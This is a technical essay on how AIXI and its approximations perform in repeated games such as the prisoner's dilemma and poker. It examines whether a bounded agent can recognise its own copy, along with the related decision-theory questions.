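| Stag Hunt | 2 | 2 | 10 | 27 | Managed neither |
| Chicken | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 | Managed two but not three |
| Battle of the Sexes | 2 | 2 | 10 | 27 | Failed at three |

The agent's actual estimates change with every response it sees, so the formula is only approximate. For a run of two in Stag Hunt, it gives a threshold of ten rounds, while the simulated agent needed nine. But it accounts for the pattern of successes and failures, including the surprising result that Stag Hunt was harder than the prisoner's dilemma.

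The factor $2^n$ makes the required horizon grow exponentially with the length of the run. A brute-force planner's work in turn grows exponentially with the horizon, because each further round multiplies the number of possible histories by four. There are about 65,000 possible histories for 8 rounds, about a billion for 15, and about 18 quadrillion for 27.

A deep enough search still fails if the agent abandons its plan halfway, which can happen when the agent uses a moving window. In Stag Hunt, an agent with a moving window of nine rounds did not learn to cooperate with the opponent that requires two cooperative moves, but an agent whose horizon shrank from nine rounds did. The agent with the shrinking horizon did at least as well as the one with the moving window in all the games.

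### AIξ against AIξ

When Poland and Hutter had two identical AIξ agents play the prisoner's dilemma, the agents made the same move in every round. Each saw only two of the four possible outcomes and never found out how the other would respond after a round in which their moves differed. Poland and Hutter report that this kept the agents from learning correctly. The same problem occurred in Stag Hunt and Chicken.

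The experimenters then gave the second agent a different search depth so that the two would no longer move in step. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither agent learned to cooperate even then. In Chicken, an agent with a depth of nine came to defect constantly, and its opponent with a depth of eight gave way.

In Matching Pennies, two identical agents always showed the same side of the coin, so the row player, which wins when the coins match, took 4 points in every round. The column player never broke this pattern, even though showing the other side would have won it the round. When the agents differed, both learned to alternate.

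The Battle of the Sexes was the exception. When the two agents coordinate in this game, they receive different numbers of points, so their experiences diverge the first time they coordinate. They learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 3 points, the best joint result available.

These matches are the closest any of the simulations come to AIXI playing against its equal, but they are weak evidence. AIξ makes no random choices, so each pairing yields one fixed sequence of moves, and Poland and Hutter report only a few pairings. Neither agent's hypothesis class contains an opponent that learns. The failure to cooperate at unequal depths could come from the small hypothesis class, the short search or the difficulty of two learners adapting to each other, and the experiments do not separate these causes.

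### MC-AIXI-CTW at rock-paper-scissors and poker

MC-AIXI-CTW has a much larger hypothesis class. In tests by Veness and colleagues, it could use the last 32 bits of history in rock-paper-scissors and the last 42 in poker. It samples possible futures instead of searching all of them, but Veness and colleagues still call full Bayesian exploration computationally intractable unless the planning horizon is unrealistically small. They made the agent play at random part of the time instead, less often as it gained experience. In rock-paper-scissors, about nine moves in ten were still random after 10,000 rounds. To measure what the agent had learned, they switched off the random moves and averaged its reward over the next 5,000 rounds.

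The rock-paper-scissors opponent repeated rock after winning a round with it, and otherwise chose at random. The agent gained 1 point for a win and lost 1 for a loss. To exploit the opponent's bias fully, the agent has to play scissors whenever the opponent is choosing at random. Every move has the same expected score in such a round, but scissors loses to rock one time in three, which lets the agent win the next round for certain by playing paper. This strategy averages 0.25 points a round.

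MC-AIXI-CTW scored 0.25. A simpler planner with the same learned model, which assumed that all its moves after the next one would be random, scored 0.20. Looking further ahead therefore helped, because the agent profited from a defeat that set up a later win. MC-AIXI-CTW reached 0.25 with about 10,000 rounds of experience and 5,000 simulated futures per decision, and each decision took 2.5 seconds. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) tested an earlier version on the same game, and that version needed a million rounds. Active-LZ, a competing algorithm that builds its predictions from a data-compression method, still had not reached the best score after 100 million rounds.

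Kuhn poker is played with one king, one queen and one jack. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and can then pass or bet a second chip. Players can bluff even in a game this small. MC-AIXI-CTW always acted second, against an opponent that played a Nash equilibrium strategy. Against that strategy, the second player can win at most 1/18 of a chip per round on average, or about 0.056. The agent scored 0.06 to two decimal places, and it started without knowing the rules or its opponent's strategy.

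This took five million rounds, because an advantage of a twentieth of a chip is hard to detect among swings of a chip or more. The simpler planner also scored 0.06. The agent makes only one decision per round, and nothing it does affects the next deal, so looking further ahead does not improve its score.

Veness and colleagues also had the agent play noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random. According to the 2010 paper, the main difficulty was learning to avoid illegal moves, which lost the game immediately. Hutter had expected AIXI to learn this first in such games.

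All three opponents used fixed strategies. The poker player's strategy allowed for bluffs but never changed in response to the agent, and the other two followed simple rules. None of them punished the agent for its thousands of random moves, as an unforgiving player in a prisoner's dilemma would have done. The players also could not gain by cooperating, since in all three games each player wins at the other's expense. The results show that MC-AIXI-CTW can find and exploit a stable pattern in an opponent's play, but they provide little evidence about whether it would cooperate with an opponent that responds to it.

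### Later runs

Few other tests exist. In *A computational approximation to the AIXI model* (2007), Pankov proposed randomly sampling programs according to their algorithmic probability, which favors short programs, and planning with the sample. His abstract presents the method as a way to handle real-world problems with limited computing power and doesn't mention games. Veness and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on approximating AIXI, cited Poland and Hutter for repeated games and Pankov only for his sampling method. In 2017, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter still contrasted the field's many optimality theorems with its lack of empirical work in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. No published experiment appears to have tested MC-AIXI-CTW in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and AIXItl is too slow to run in practice.

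*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduced AIQI, an agent that predicts the total reward following each of its actions without using a model of the environment. One version, AIQI-CTW, uses the same kind of context trees as MC-AIXI-CTW. Both agents played biased rock-paper-scissors and Kuhn poker, two games on which MC-AIXI-CTW had been tested before. Each experiment was run eight times, and AIQI-CTW got more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time.

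To keep the running time manageable, the experimenters stopped MC-AIXI-CTW after 10,000 rounds, which in poker was one five-hundredth of the experience it had needed in 2011. The agent also simulated only 200 futures per decision, one twenty-fifth of the number it had used for its best score in rock-paper-scissors. The paper acknowledges that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation, so the comparison concerns how much computation good play requires. The opponents were the same fixed ones as before.

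In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) also used the prisoner's dilemma, but with agents more distantly related to AIXI. They describe these agents as a practical approximation of the ones in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which treat themselves as part of the world they model. A small neural network replaces the Bayesian mixture and predicts the agent's own moves, the opponent's moves and the rewards. To choose a move, the agent simulates 15 rounds ahead with this network and then raises the probability of moves that led to more reward.

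Each game lasted 100 rounds. A learner played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly generated opponent, which had fixed probabilities of cooperating on the first move and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Opponents of almost exactly this kind made up AIξ's hypothesis class in 2005. The network first trained on 200,000 games between such players. Each of the 30 phases that followed added 20,000 new games, and the network retrained on all the games accumulated so far. Across ten repetitions of the experiment, the learners came to cooperate with one another.

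Weis and colleagues ran three further experiments to explain this result. An agent trained only against the random opponents learned to work out which opponent it was facing within a single game and play the best response. The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, getting it to cooperate while taking the larger share of the points. When two of these extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

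The result does not show that AIXI's way of planning leads to cooperation. A standard reinforcement learner with no model of the world also learned to cooperate in the mixed population, though it sometimes fell back into mutual defection in the test between two extortionists. The cooperation also developed over hundreds of thousands of games, whereas AIξ had to learn everything in one game of 100 rounds.

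Cooperation depended on training against a mixture of opponents. Learners that trained only against another learner, with no random opponents, ended in mutual defection. So did learners in the mixed population that were told at the start of each game either a random opponent's exact strategy or that the opponent was a fellow learner. Weis and colleagues attribute this to the learners no longer needing to work out their opponent's strategy during play, so that they did not adapt within the game and their opponents could not influence them.

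## Can a bounded agent recognise an opponent that is its own copy?

In 2005, Poland and Hutter paired identical AIξ agents. Neither agent could learn that the other would always match its move, because its hypothesis class contained no opponent that could react to its current move. In 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that AIXItl would fail against its copy because an agent of this kind was too large to fit inside its own models.

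### The 2003 dispute

Yudkowsky made his argument on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence. He had promised an intuitively fair, physically realisable challenge that a rational mind could meet using reasoning unavailable to AIXItl. Success would be measured only by reward. The challenge was a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. The organiser duplicates the entrant, gives both copies the same inputs, and rewards each according to the two moves. The entrant can be AIXItl or a simulated human mind that runs within $t$ and $l$, the limits on AIXItl's candidate programs.

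A human playing their own copy can reason that the other player is having the same thoughts and will reach the same conclusion. Either both cooperate and get 3 points each, or both defect and get 1 each. This reasoning rests on what Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: Status of Superrationality*, called the Golden Law: identical or sufficiently similar decision processes produce identical or correlated outputs, wherever they run. He recommended choosing as if one's decision controlled the output of the shared process, not just of one machine. A player can do this without caring about the other player's score.

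Hal Finney had objected that game theorists generally consider cooperation irrational here even though it gives a better outcome, much as they do taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky replied that the game theorists were wrong about rationality. They disagreed about what an agent should do once it expects the two moves to match, whereas Yudkowsky's complaint about AIXItl was that it could not form that expectation.

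Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI system called Novamente, had already written that he did not believe the broader claim that humans can easily solve some physical problems that AIXI cannot solve even in principle. He later said that he had not thought very hard about AIXI or AIXItl, and that what he noticed about them in a few spare moments was little indication of what his team would notice about Novamente, which they understood far better.

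These answers bear mostly on Yudkowsky's larger purpose, which was to test Goertzel's intuitions about AI safety. AIXI suited the test because its definition is complete, so nobody could defend it by appealing to features still to be added. Whether the copy argument works is a separate matter, and depends on four steps:

1. In each cycle AIXItl may run every program of up to $l$ bits for $t$ steps, so a single move takes it about $t\cdot2^l$ steps.
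2. None of those programs may run for more than $t$ steps, so none can simulate an opponent that needs $t\cdot2^l$.
3. AIXItl has no representation of "the program that I am", so it cannot recognise the opponent as the same program without simulating it.
4. It therefore has no reason to expect matching moves, and it defects.

### Simulating a copy and predicting its move

The first two steps are correct about simulation. A candidate program would need about $2^l$ times its allotted time to run the copy step by step. AIXItl's program is short, consisting of a fixed set of instructions plus the values of its limits, so the obstacle is time rather than length. A candidate could save some time by storing a list of the programs that passed AIXItl's proof test, but that list could be far longer than $l$ bits.

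Similarly, the simulated human can't run a complete simulation of itself and still have time to think about the result. It passes the challenge because it can reason about its copy without simulating it, so the difference between the two entrants must come from the third step.

Predicting a move can also be much easier than simulating the player. AIXItl always adopts the move of one of its candidates, so in every cycle some program within the limits prints the copy's move. However, a candidate cannot work out by brute force which program that will be.

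A far simpler program can also predict a copy's move. In AIXI's formalism, the environment program reads the agent's action before it prints the percept, so it can report that action back as the opponent's move and look up the payoff. This "matching rule" runs in a few steps and always predicts a copy's move correctly, even though it contains nothing about how either player decides.

Suppose an agent plays 20 rounds against its copy, with an irregular mix of cooperation and defection. The hypothesis that the opponent always makes the same move as the agent predicts every move, while the hypothesis that the opponent tosses a coin gives the sequence a probability of about one in a million. A program with the 20 moves written into it would fit as well as the matching rule, but it would need about 20 extra bits, which reduces its weight by a factor of about a million. If the agent defected in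 all 20 rounds, however, the hypothesis that the opponent always defects would also be short and fit equally well, so the agent has to vary its own moves to learn that the opponent's moves vary with them.

Even then, the agent cannot tell from the evidence whether the matching rule or a complete simulation of the copy is correct. Both predict the same move in every round that occurs, and they differ only in what the copy would have done if the agent had moved differently. If both players defected, the simulation implies that the copy would have defected whatever the agent did, while the matching rule implies that it would have cooperated if the agent had. Copies with matching inputs always make the same move, so no round can test this difference. If the simulation takes 100 bits more to write down, it starts with $2^{100}$ times less weight than the matching rule, and further play does not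 change that ratio.

An agent that relied on a perfect simulation of its copy would have less reason to cooperate than one that relied on the crude rule, because the simulation presents the opponent's move as already fixed. *AIXI and Existential Despair* describes a related danger for physical approximations of AIXI. It repeats the claim that such an agent could not recognise itself in a mirror, but treats this as a mild failure. It argues that the agent is likely to develop a reductionist model of the world, doubt that its decisions have any effect, and start behaving erratically. If the model derives the agent's output from its hardware, it predicts the same outcome whichever action the agent considers.

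### Limits on policies and limits on hypotheses

The second step concerns the programs AIXItl runs, which are policies, but the size argument treats them as the agent's hypotheses about the world. Hutter put no time limit on the environment programs in ξ, and in an April 2002 message that Dai (2002) quoted in *Re: decision theory papers*, he said he assumed only that the environment follows some computable probability distribution. A copy of AIXItl meets this condition, but a copy of AIXI does not because AIXI is uncomputable. As a claim about which opponents the mixture contains, the size argument therefore applies to AIXI playing AIXI but fails for AIXItl playing AIXItl.

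AIXItl still cannot make full use of ξ, because it relies on its candidates' provably cautious estimates. In a single round, a candidate that cannot run the copy is guaranteed at least 1 point against it by defecting, but might get 0 by cooperating. A cautious estimate would therefore count this environment in favour of defection, whatever the copy would actually do. The matching rule is quick to run, so a candidate can count its full payoffs of 3 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting. AIXItl's choice depends on the weights of these and many other environments and on which estimates it can prove, so the copy's size alone does not determine it.

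The argument is stronger against agents whose hypotheses are bounded. The planner that Hutter found unsatisfactory considers only environments of at most $l$ bits and $t$ steps, but it takes far more than $t$ steps to make each decision, so its class does not contain its copy. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) calls this kind of mismatch typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. A class that excludes the exact copy may still contain the matching rule, depending on how the designer chose the class.

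| Agent | Does the agent's mixture contain its exact copy? | Does it contain the matching rule? |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No, because AIXI is uncomputable | Yes |
| AIXItl | Yes, but its candidate programs cannot run the copy | Yes |
| Planner limited to environments of $l$ bits and $t$ steps | No | Yes |
| AIξ in the 2005 simulations | No | No |
| MC-AIXI-CTW | No | Yes |

The AIξ agent of 2005 lacked the matching rule, even though the rule is simpler than many of the strategies it could represent. MC-AIXI-CTW can learn the rule because its forecasts take its current action into account. Suppose it has cooperated ten times and its opponent has cooperated each time. A tree that looks back only as far as the current action gives a probability of $10.5/11$, or about 95 per cent, that the opponent will cooperate if the agent does so again. The agent needs separate experience of defecting to learn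 that its opponent matches defection too. The two copies must also receive the same random numbers, or their moves would soon diverge.

### Bensinger's restatement

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) revives the size argument in a dialogue with Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. He mainly discusses death and damage, arguing that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head because none of its hypotheses properly represents its computation as depending on a physical machine.

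Someone who has never taken a hallucinogen can observe its effects on others and draw conclusions about himself, because he believes that his brain is like theirs. According to Bensinger, AIXI and AIXItl cannot do this, because the whole agent is missing from its own hypothesis space. He argues that even two physically identical agents could never fully understand each other or draw direct inferences from the other's computations to their own. He adds that AIXItl can't form hypotheses larger than $tl$, while a similar AIXItl has a size of roughly $t\cdot2^l$. But the second figure measures running time, not length, and Hutter's limits do not apply to environments. Bensinger's size comparison is a fair description only of what AIXItl's candidate programs can run.

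Xia replies that a small program can contain generalisations about a larger one, just as a brain can think about a galaxy. Bensinger answers that a program with a correct view of AIXI's place in the world would first have to predict the agent's percepts better than rival programs do. Some simpler program will account for the past equally well and then mispredict the future. This problem is serious for death, which the agent cannot learn about by experiencing it, but much less so for a copy's moves, because each round tests the matching rule and the rule is already very simple.

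Yudkowsky had conceded something close to Xia's point in 2003. Before Yudkowsky revealed his challenge, the AI researcher Shane Legg guessed that it would ask AIXItl to judge mathematical statements of the kind that Kurt Gödel proved undecidable within a formal system. Yudkowsky said that AIXItl would do well at this because it would learn to imitate whoever set the questions. The imitation would be perfect if a program within AIXItl's limits could achieve that, and otherwise at least as good as any human could manage within the same limits. If AIXItl can learn a useful approximation of a question-setter that exceeds its limits, the size of its copy doesn't imply that it can learn nothing useful about the copy.

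Commenters on Bensinger's dialogue disagreed about how much an approximate model could achieve. One proposed putting several AIXItl agents in a room with cameras and mirrors, and letting each observe the others' percepts and rewards. The shortest program that explains all this data might compute the observing agent in the same way as the others. Another commenter objected that AIXItl's hypothesis space cannot contain a full model of AIXItl, or therefore of its duplicate. But the proposal requires only that the agent discover a similarity, so this objection doesn't answer it. One AIXI specialist who responded to Bensinger's criticisms also denied that the agent had to be in its own hypothesis class for the questions under discussion.

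### Does the agent need a concept of itself?

The third step of Yudkowsky's argument holds up better than the second. Nothing in AIXI's mixture marks any program or object as the agent. As Bensinger puts it, AIXI can consider every physical hypothesis about the world but not every hypothesis about its own location in it.

One commenter imagined that AIXI finds a computer, called BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own actions. AIXI might then infer that its actions affect the world only through BRAIN, and avoid damaging it. Bensinger found the scenario reasonable, but replied that AIXI would regard BRAIN as a tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot. This is a limitation for an agent that has to foresee what would happen if someone altered its mind. It matters less in a prisoner's dilemma, because the planner needs only to forecast the opponent's move for each of its own possible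 moves. An agent that has learned that the moves match can make this forecast without knowing why they match.

A concept of itself becomes useful when the agent has never played this opponent. Suppose the agent has played many others and sees a new opponent's source code before playing it for a single round. It can conclude that they will make the same move only if it knows that the code is its own, or has learned from earlier games that opponents with this code move as it does.

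Cole Wyeth, in a comment on Bensinger's dialogue, reported Hutter's view that an agent will form a model of itself by watching its own actions through a camera, as a person can see their hand writing and read the words. The model would cover the agent's hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions. To recognise a copy, however, the agent would have to find its own decision process in the opponent's code, and the model may leave that process out. Another commenter suggested giving AIXItl a description of its own source code so that it could find copies of itself in its models of the world. This would change the agent, because AIXItl as Hutter defined it is not built to model itself.

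### Is one unrepeated choice a fair test?

Defenders of AIXI have objected to such thought experiments because AIXI and its approximations are reinforcement learners, which nobody should expect to do well in a one-shot game. At the start of its first cycle, AIXItl has received no percepts, so it knows neither the payoffs nor that it has an opponent. The simulated human arrives with a lifetime of experience and can understand an explanation of the rules. For a fair comparison, AIXItl would first need a similar education.

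One critic of AIXI replied that he had assumed the agent was already trained on the game. The difficulty of the test then depends on the kind of training. A hundred practice rounds against the copy would give the agent direct evidence for the matching rule, provided that it varied its moves. If it practised against other opponents and then played one round against a copy, it would have to infer the match from what it could see of the opponent. Yudkowsky's challenge is hardest in this second form, where AIXItl could lose points because it lacks a self-model.

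A later reader of the 2003 exchange objected to judging minds by a few selected games, such as the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem. For every game that rewards the ability to recognise a copy, he argued, there are others in which that ability is useless or even looks undesirable. Another reader answered that the prisoner's dilemma is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation and so was hardly cherry-picked. The choice of game is less unusual than the challenge's rule that every entrant plays its own copy. Under that rule, a program that always cooperates gets 3 points without recognising anything, though it would get nothing against a defector.

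The rule also gives each entrant a different opponent. The human faces another human-sized mind, while AIXItl faces a program that takes $2^l$ times as long as any of its candidates. An unsigned message in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a collection on Hutter's website, gives a loose version of AIXItl's guarantee, that it is provably as intelligent as any program up to a given length, apart from constant factors. If AIXItl defected against its copy while a human within the limits cooperated with his, that would count against reading the guarantee to mean that AIXItl must do at least as well in every contest. It would not contradict Hutter's theorem, which compares the values that programs can justify under one fixed mixture of environments and does not cover contests in which the environment changes with the entrant.

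## What follows if the agent assumes that the opponent's move does not depend on its own?

An agent that makes this assumption defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, even against a copy of itself. It can still cooperate in a repeated game, but only to influence later rounds. A designer introduces the assumption when adapting AIXI to a game in which both players move at once; it is not part of AIXI's definition.

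### Where the assumption enters

Write $a_t$ for the agent's move in round $t$ and $b_t$ for the opponent's. Poland and Hutter required every environment $\rho$ in their AIξ agent's class to satisfy

$$\rho(b_t\mid a_{1:t},\,b_{1:t-1})=\rho(b_t\mid a_{1:t-1},\,b_{1:t-1}).$$

Only the left side includes the agent's current move, $a_t$, so the equality means that the agent's forecast for this round is the same whichever move it considers. The opponent may still respond to $a_t$ from the next round on, so tit for tat satisfies the equation.

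Poland and Hutter's reason was that the opponent does not know the agent's move when it chooses its own. That is true of simultaneous play, but the equation also requires that the agent's move carry no information about the opponent's. Two copies of the same agent with matching inputs make the same move, even though neither knows what the other will do.

AIXI's own restriction on timing is weaker. Veness and colleagues state it as

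$$\rho(x_{1:n-1}\mid a_{1:n-1})=\sum_{x_n}\rho(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n}),$$

where $x$ stands for percepts. Adding up the probabilities of every possible percept in round $n$ removes $a_n$ from the equation, so an action cannot affect earlier percepts. The percept in round $n$ comes after $a_n$ and may depend on it in any way. In a game it has to, because it includes the agent's payoff. A designer who wants independence must therefore separate the opponent's move from the payoff and apply Poland and Hutter's equation only to the move.

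MC-AIXI-CTW does not make this separation. It adds its current action to the context before it predicts any part of the percept. Suppose one bit encodes each player's move, and the opponent's move is the first bit of the percept. The most recent bit in the context is then the agent's current move, so any tree that uses the context must test that move first. The tree that ignores the context has a one-bit code and a starting weight of 1/2. All the other trees share the remaining 1/2 and can give different forecasts for the agent's two possible moves. The simplest of them tests only the current move and has a three-bit code, which gives it a weight of 1/8. Tit for tat needs a larger tree because it depends on the agent's move in the previous round, so the agent treats an opponent that copies its last move as more complex than one that matches its current move.

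### One round

Suppose the agent gives weight $p$ to the hypothesis that the opponent makes the same move as the agent, and weight $1-p$ to the hypothesis that the opponent cooperates with probability $q$ whatever the agent does. The expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Matching opponent (weight $p$) | Independent opponent (weight $1-p$) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | $3q$ |
| Agent defects | 1 | $1+3q$ |

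Cooperating gains 2 points against the matching opponent and loses 1 against the independent one, so its expected advantage is

$$2p-(1-p)=3p-1.$$

The agent cooperates when $p$ exceeds 1/3, regardless of $q$. The value of $q$ would matter if the gain from defecting depended on the opponent's move. The independence assumption sets $p$ to zero, so defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating.

The same threshold applied to the discount factor $\gamma$ against tit for tat, where the agent multiplied the loss of cooperation by $\gamma$ because it came a round later. Here the loss is immediate but uncertain, so the agent multiplies it by $p$.

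The rule generalizes to opponents that match the agent's move only some of the time. Let $\Delta$ be the forecast probability that the opponent cooperates if the agent does, minus the probability that it cooperates if the agent defects. The advantage of cooperating is then $3\Delta-1$, which is positive when $\Delta>1/3$. An opponent that matches the agent's move with probability 0.7, whichever move that is, gives $\Delta=0.7-0.3=0.4$, so cooperating is better. If the probability of matching is 0.6, $\Delta$ is only 0.2 and defecting is better.

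The agent's mixture may also contain the reverse rule, that the opponent always makes the opposite of the agent's move. If that rule has weight $r$, then $\Delta=p-r$. The reverse rule is about as easy to program as the matching rule, so an agent with no evidence has little reason to favour either, and it defects. In MC-AIXI-CTW the two possibilities cancel exactly, because every leaf of every tree starts with a probability of 1/2. In AIXI the balance depends on the universal machine. A machine with a very short instruction for repeating its input could put $p$ above 1/3 from the start, and AIXI's definition allows such a machine.

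An agent playing a copy of itself needs evidence that their moves will match before it will reliably cooperate in a single round. If it learned the payoffs by playing opponents whose moves did not depend on its own, it will expect the same of its copy and defect.

### Learning the match

Suppose the agent starts with $p=0.01$, and its only other hypothesis is that the opponent tosses a fair coin. Each round in which the moves match doubles the odds in favour of the matching rule, so after $n$ such rounds they are $2^n$ to 99. After five rounds $p$ is about 0.24, and after six it is about 0.39, which is above the threshold. An agent that considers one round at a time therefore starts cooperating in the seventh round, and so does its copy, because it has seen the same history.

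The coin hypothesis is easy to refute because it fits any run of moves badly. Suppose instead that the agent starts with weights of 0.01 on the matching rule, 0.49 on the coin and 0.50 on an opponent that always defects. If both players only ever defect, the matching rule and the permanent defector both predict every move correctly, so their odds stay at 1 to 50. The coin's weight shrinks towards zero, but $p$ never rises above 1/51, or about 2 per cent, however many rounds they play.

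A single cooperative move would settle the question. If the opponent is a copy, both players cooperate at once and can continue to do so, which earns the agent 2 points more per round than mutual defection. If the opponent always defects, the agent loses 1 point and goes back to defecting. With $h$ rounds left, the test is worthwhile if

$$2hp>1-p,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{1}{2h+1}.$$

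With one round left, the agent cooperates only if $p$ is above 1/3. With $p=1/51$, it must look at least 26 rounds ahead to cooperate. A planner that looks eight rounds ahead needs $p$ above 1/17, so it would keep defecting against its copy.

An agent that knows it is playing tit for tat defects in the last round, but one that is certain its opponent will match its current move cooperates even then, because it expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

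MC-AIXI-CTW has to learn separately what follows each of its own moves. If it used only its two simplest trees, the tree that ignores its current move would start with four times the weight of the tree that tests only that move. After two rounds of mutual cooperation and two of mutual defection, the odds would be 3 to 2 in favour of the tree that tests the move. That tree puts the probability of the opponent's cooperation at 5/6 if the agent cooperates and 1/6 if it defects, while the other tree puts it at 1/2 in both cases. Averaged over the two trees, cooperating raises the predicted probability that the opponent cooperates by $0.6\times\tfrac{2}{3}=0.4$, so the agent cooperates. The full agent averages over many more trees, and the number of rounds it needs would differ.

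If the independence assumption is built in, $\Delta$ stays at zero whatever the evidence, so the agent has to explain matching moves in some other way. The AIξ agent of 2005 estimated how often its opponent cooperated after each outcome of the previous round. Suppose it and its copy defect nine times and then both cooperate. Its estimate of the probability that the opponent cooperates after mutual defection rises from 1/10 to 2/11, and it applies the new figure whichever move it is considering. Because it has treated its copy's cooperation as a response to the previous round, defection now looks slightly more attractive than before.

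The agent may not discover this mistake through prediction errors. A full simulation of the copy satisfies the independence equation and predicts every move perfectly, but an agent that relied on it would still defect in a single round.

In a repeated game, such an agent may also cooperate because it has come to believe that cooperating now will make the opponent cooperate later, which is the same reason it has to cooperate against tit for tat. The identical AIξ agents could not establish this from experience, since they never saw a round in which their moves differed.

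### Independence and dualism

The independence assumption is different from dualism, which places the agent's computation outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention a common comparison of AIXI with someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him. The game can still respond immediately to a button. Similarly, a dualistic agent can believe a hypothesis, such as the matching rule, under which its opponent's move responds immediately to its own.

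There is also a third assumption, which concerns the agent's starting weights. Wyeth and Hutter describe a mixture that contains possible policies $\pi$ for the agent as well as environments $\nu$, and gives each pair the weight

$$2^{-K(\pi)}\cdot 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

Because the prior weight is the product of a weight for the agent's policy and a weight for the environment, evidence about the policy does not change the agent's beliefs about the environment. An agent that discovered its own program would not become more confident that the opponent runs the same one. Wyeth and Hutter show that this mixture's percept predictions reduce to those of AIXI's own mixture, up to a constant factor. Modelling its own policy therefore doesn't help an agent recognise a copy of itself if the prior treats the policy and the opponent as independent.

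| Assumption | What it rules out | AIXI | AIξ in 2005 | MC-AIXI-CTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given the past, the opponent's current move does not vary with the agent's | The matching rule | No | Yes | No |
| The agent's computation lies outside the world | A world that computes or alters the agent's policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's policy is no evidence about the environment | Inferring the opponent's program from the agent's own | Yes | Yes | Yes |

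*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* contrasts embedded agents with "decoupled" ones, which treat their policies as separate from the world. It associates decoupled agency with causal decision theory, and therefore with defection against a copy. That association holds only if the agent also assumes that the copy's move does not depend on its own. AIXI is decoupled, but once it gives the matching rule enough weight, it expects its copy to cooperate if it cooperates itself.

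Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI's mixture "explicitly causal" because the action that the agent is considering is only an input to each hypothesis and does not change the hypotheses' weights. (It does in joint AIXI, a variant that also predicts its own actions.) So if an AIXI agent cooperates with its copy, it does so because it treats the copy's move as an effect of its own move. That belief is false, but the agent still predicts its payoffs correctly.

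### Causal and evidential planning over several steps

Philosophers mostly state causal and evidential decision theory for a single choice. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends both to an agent that alternates between taking actions and receiving percepts. In its model, the world contains a hidden state $s$ that can influence both the agent's actions and its percepts. In Newcomb's problem, $s$ is the content of the closed box. In a prisoner's dilemma against a good predictor, $s$ could be the move the opponent has already chosen.

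The agent's model gives a probability to each of its own possible actions in each hidden state $s$, so an action can be evidence about $s$. All the theories treat past actions as evidence, but they differ over actions the agent has not yet taken. Here $h$ is the history so far, and $\pi$ is the policy the agent intends to follow from now on.

| Theory | Belief about the hidden state | What counts as evidence |
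|---|---|---|
| Sequential causal | $\mu(s\mid h)$ | The history only |
| Sequential action-evidential | $\mu(s\mid h,a_t)$ | The history and the next action |
| Sequential policy-evidential | $\mu(s\mid h,\pi)$ | The history and the whole remaining policy |

For any given hidden state, the causal and action-evidential agents make the same forecast of the next percept. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agents' overall forecasts differ only because the agents assign different probabilities to the hidden states. Everitt and colleagues also prove that causal decision theory has only one sequential form, since a causal agent learns nothing about the present from the actions it plans to take later.

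In one example, the agent can look into the closed box before choosing. The predictor is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and the box is initially as likely to be full as empty. Looking is free, and the choice to look is not evidence about the contents. Each theory assigns the following values, in dollars, to four plans.

| Plan | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
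| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

If the action-evidential agent does not look, taking one box will be strong evidence that the box is full, so the agent expects to get $0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000=990{,}000$. If it looks, it will see a full box half the time, and its choice will no longer be evidence of whether the box is full. It will then take both boxes, for an average of 501,000. The agent therefore chooses not to look, even though looking carries no penalty.

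The policy-evidential agent counts its intention to take one box as evidence from the start, so looking and then taking one box also appears to be worth 990,000. But once it had seen the million, it would change its mind, because taking both boxes would then be worth 1,001,000. It foresees this, so it doesn't look either. The causal agent is indifferent to looking because it takes both boxes either way.

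The two evidential theories choose different actions in an example about a parasite that makes its hosts more likely to pet kittens. Illness lowers utility by 10, petting a kitten raises it by 1, and visiting the doctor lowers it by 4 but removes the risk of illness. The action-evidential agent values staying away from the doctor at about −4.3, less than the −4 for going, so it goes. The policy-evidential agent treats the fact that it would not pet a kitten if it met one as evidence that it is healthy. It values staying away at about −3.5, so it doesn't go.

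Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers obtain. By that standard, causal decision theory fails in the Newcomb problems, and evidential decision theory fails in the parasite problems, where refusing to pet a kitten does not cure the infection. They conclude that neither theory is the final answer. They also note that their diagrams leave out the logical link between two players with the same source code, because that link is not causal.

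*Embedded Agency* (2019) mentions one way to include this dependence: treat exact copies as completely under the agent's "logical control", which in the prisoner's dilemma amounts to setting $p$ to 1. This does not determine the right $p$ for an opponent whose program is only similar. Self-knowledge creates a further difficulty, because a standard Bayesian agent that knows its own source code also knows what it will do, and gives its other actions probability zero. Everitt and colleagues have to exclude this case because an evidential agent can't work out what an action would indicate if it is certain it won't take that action.

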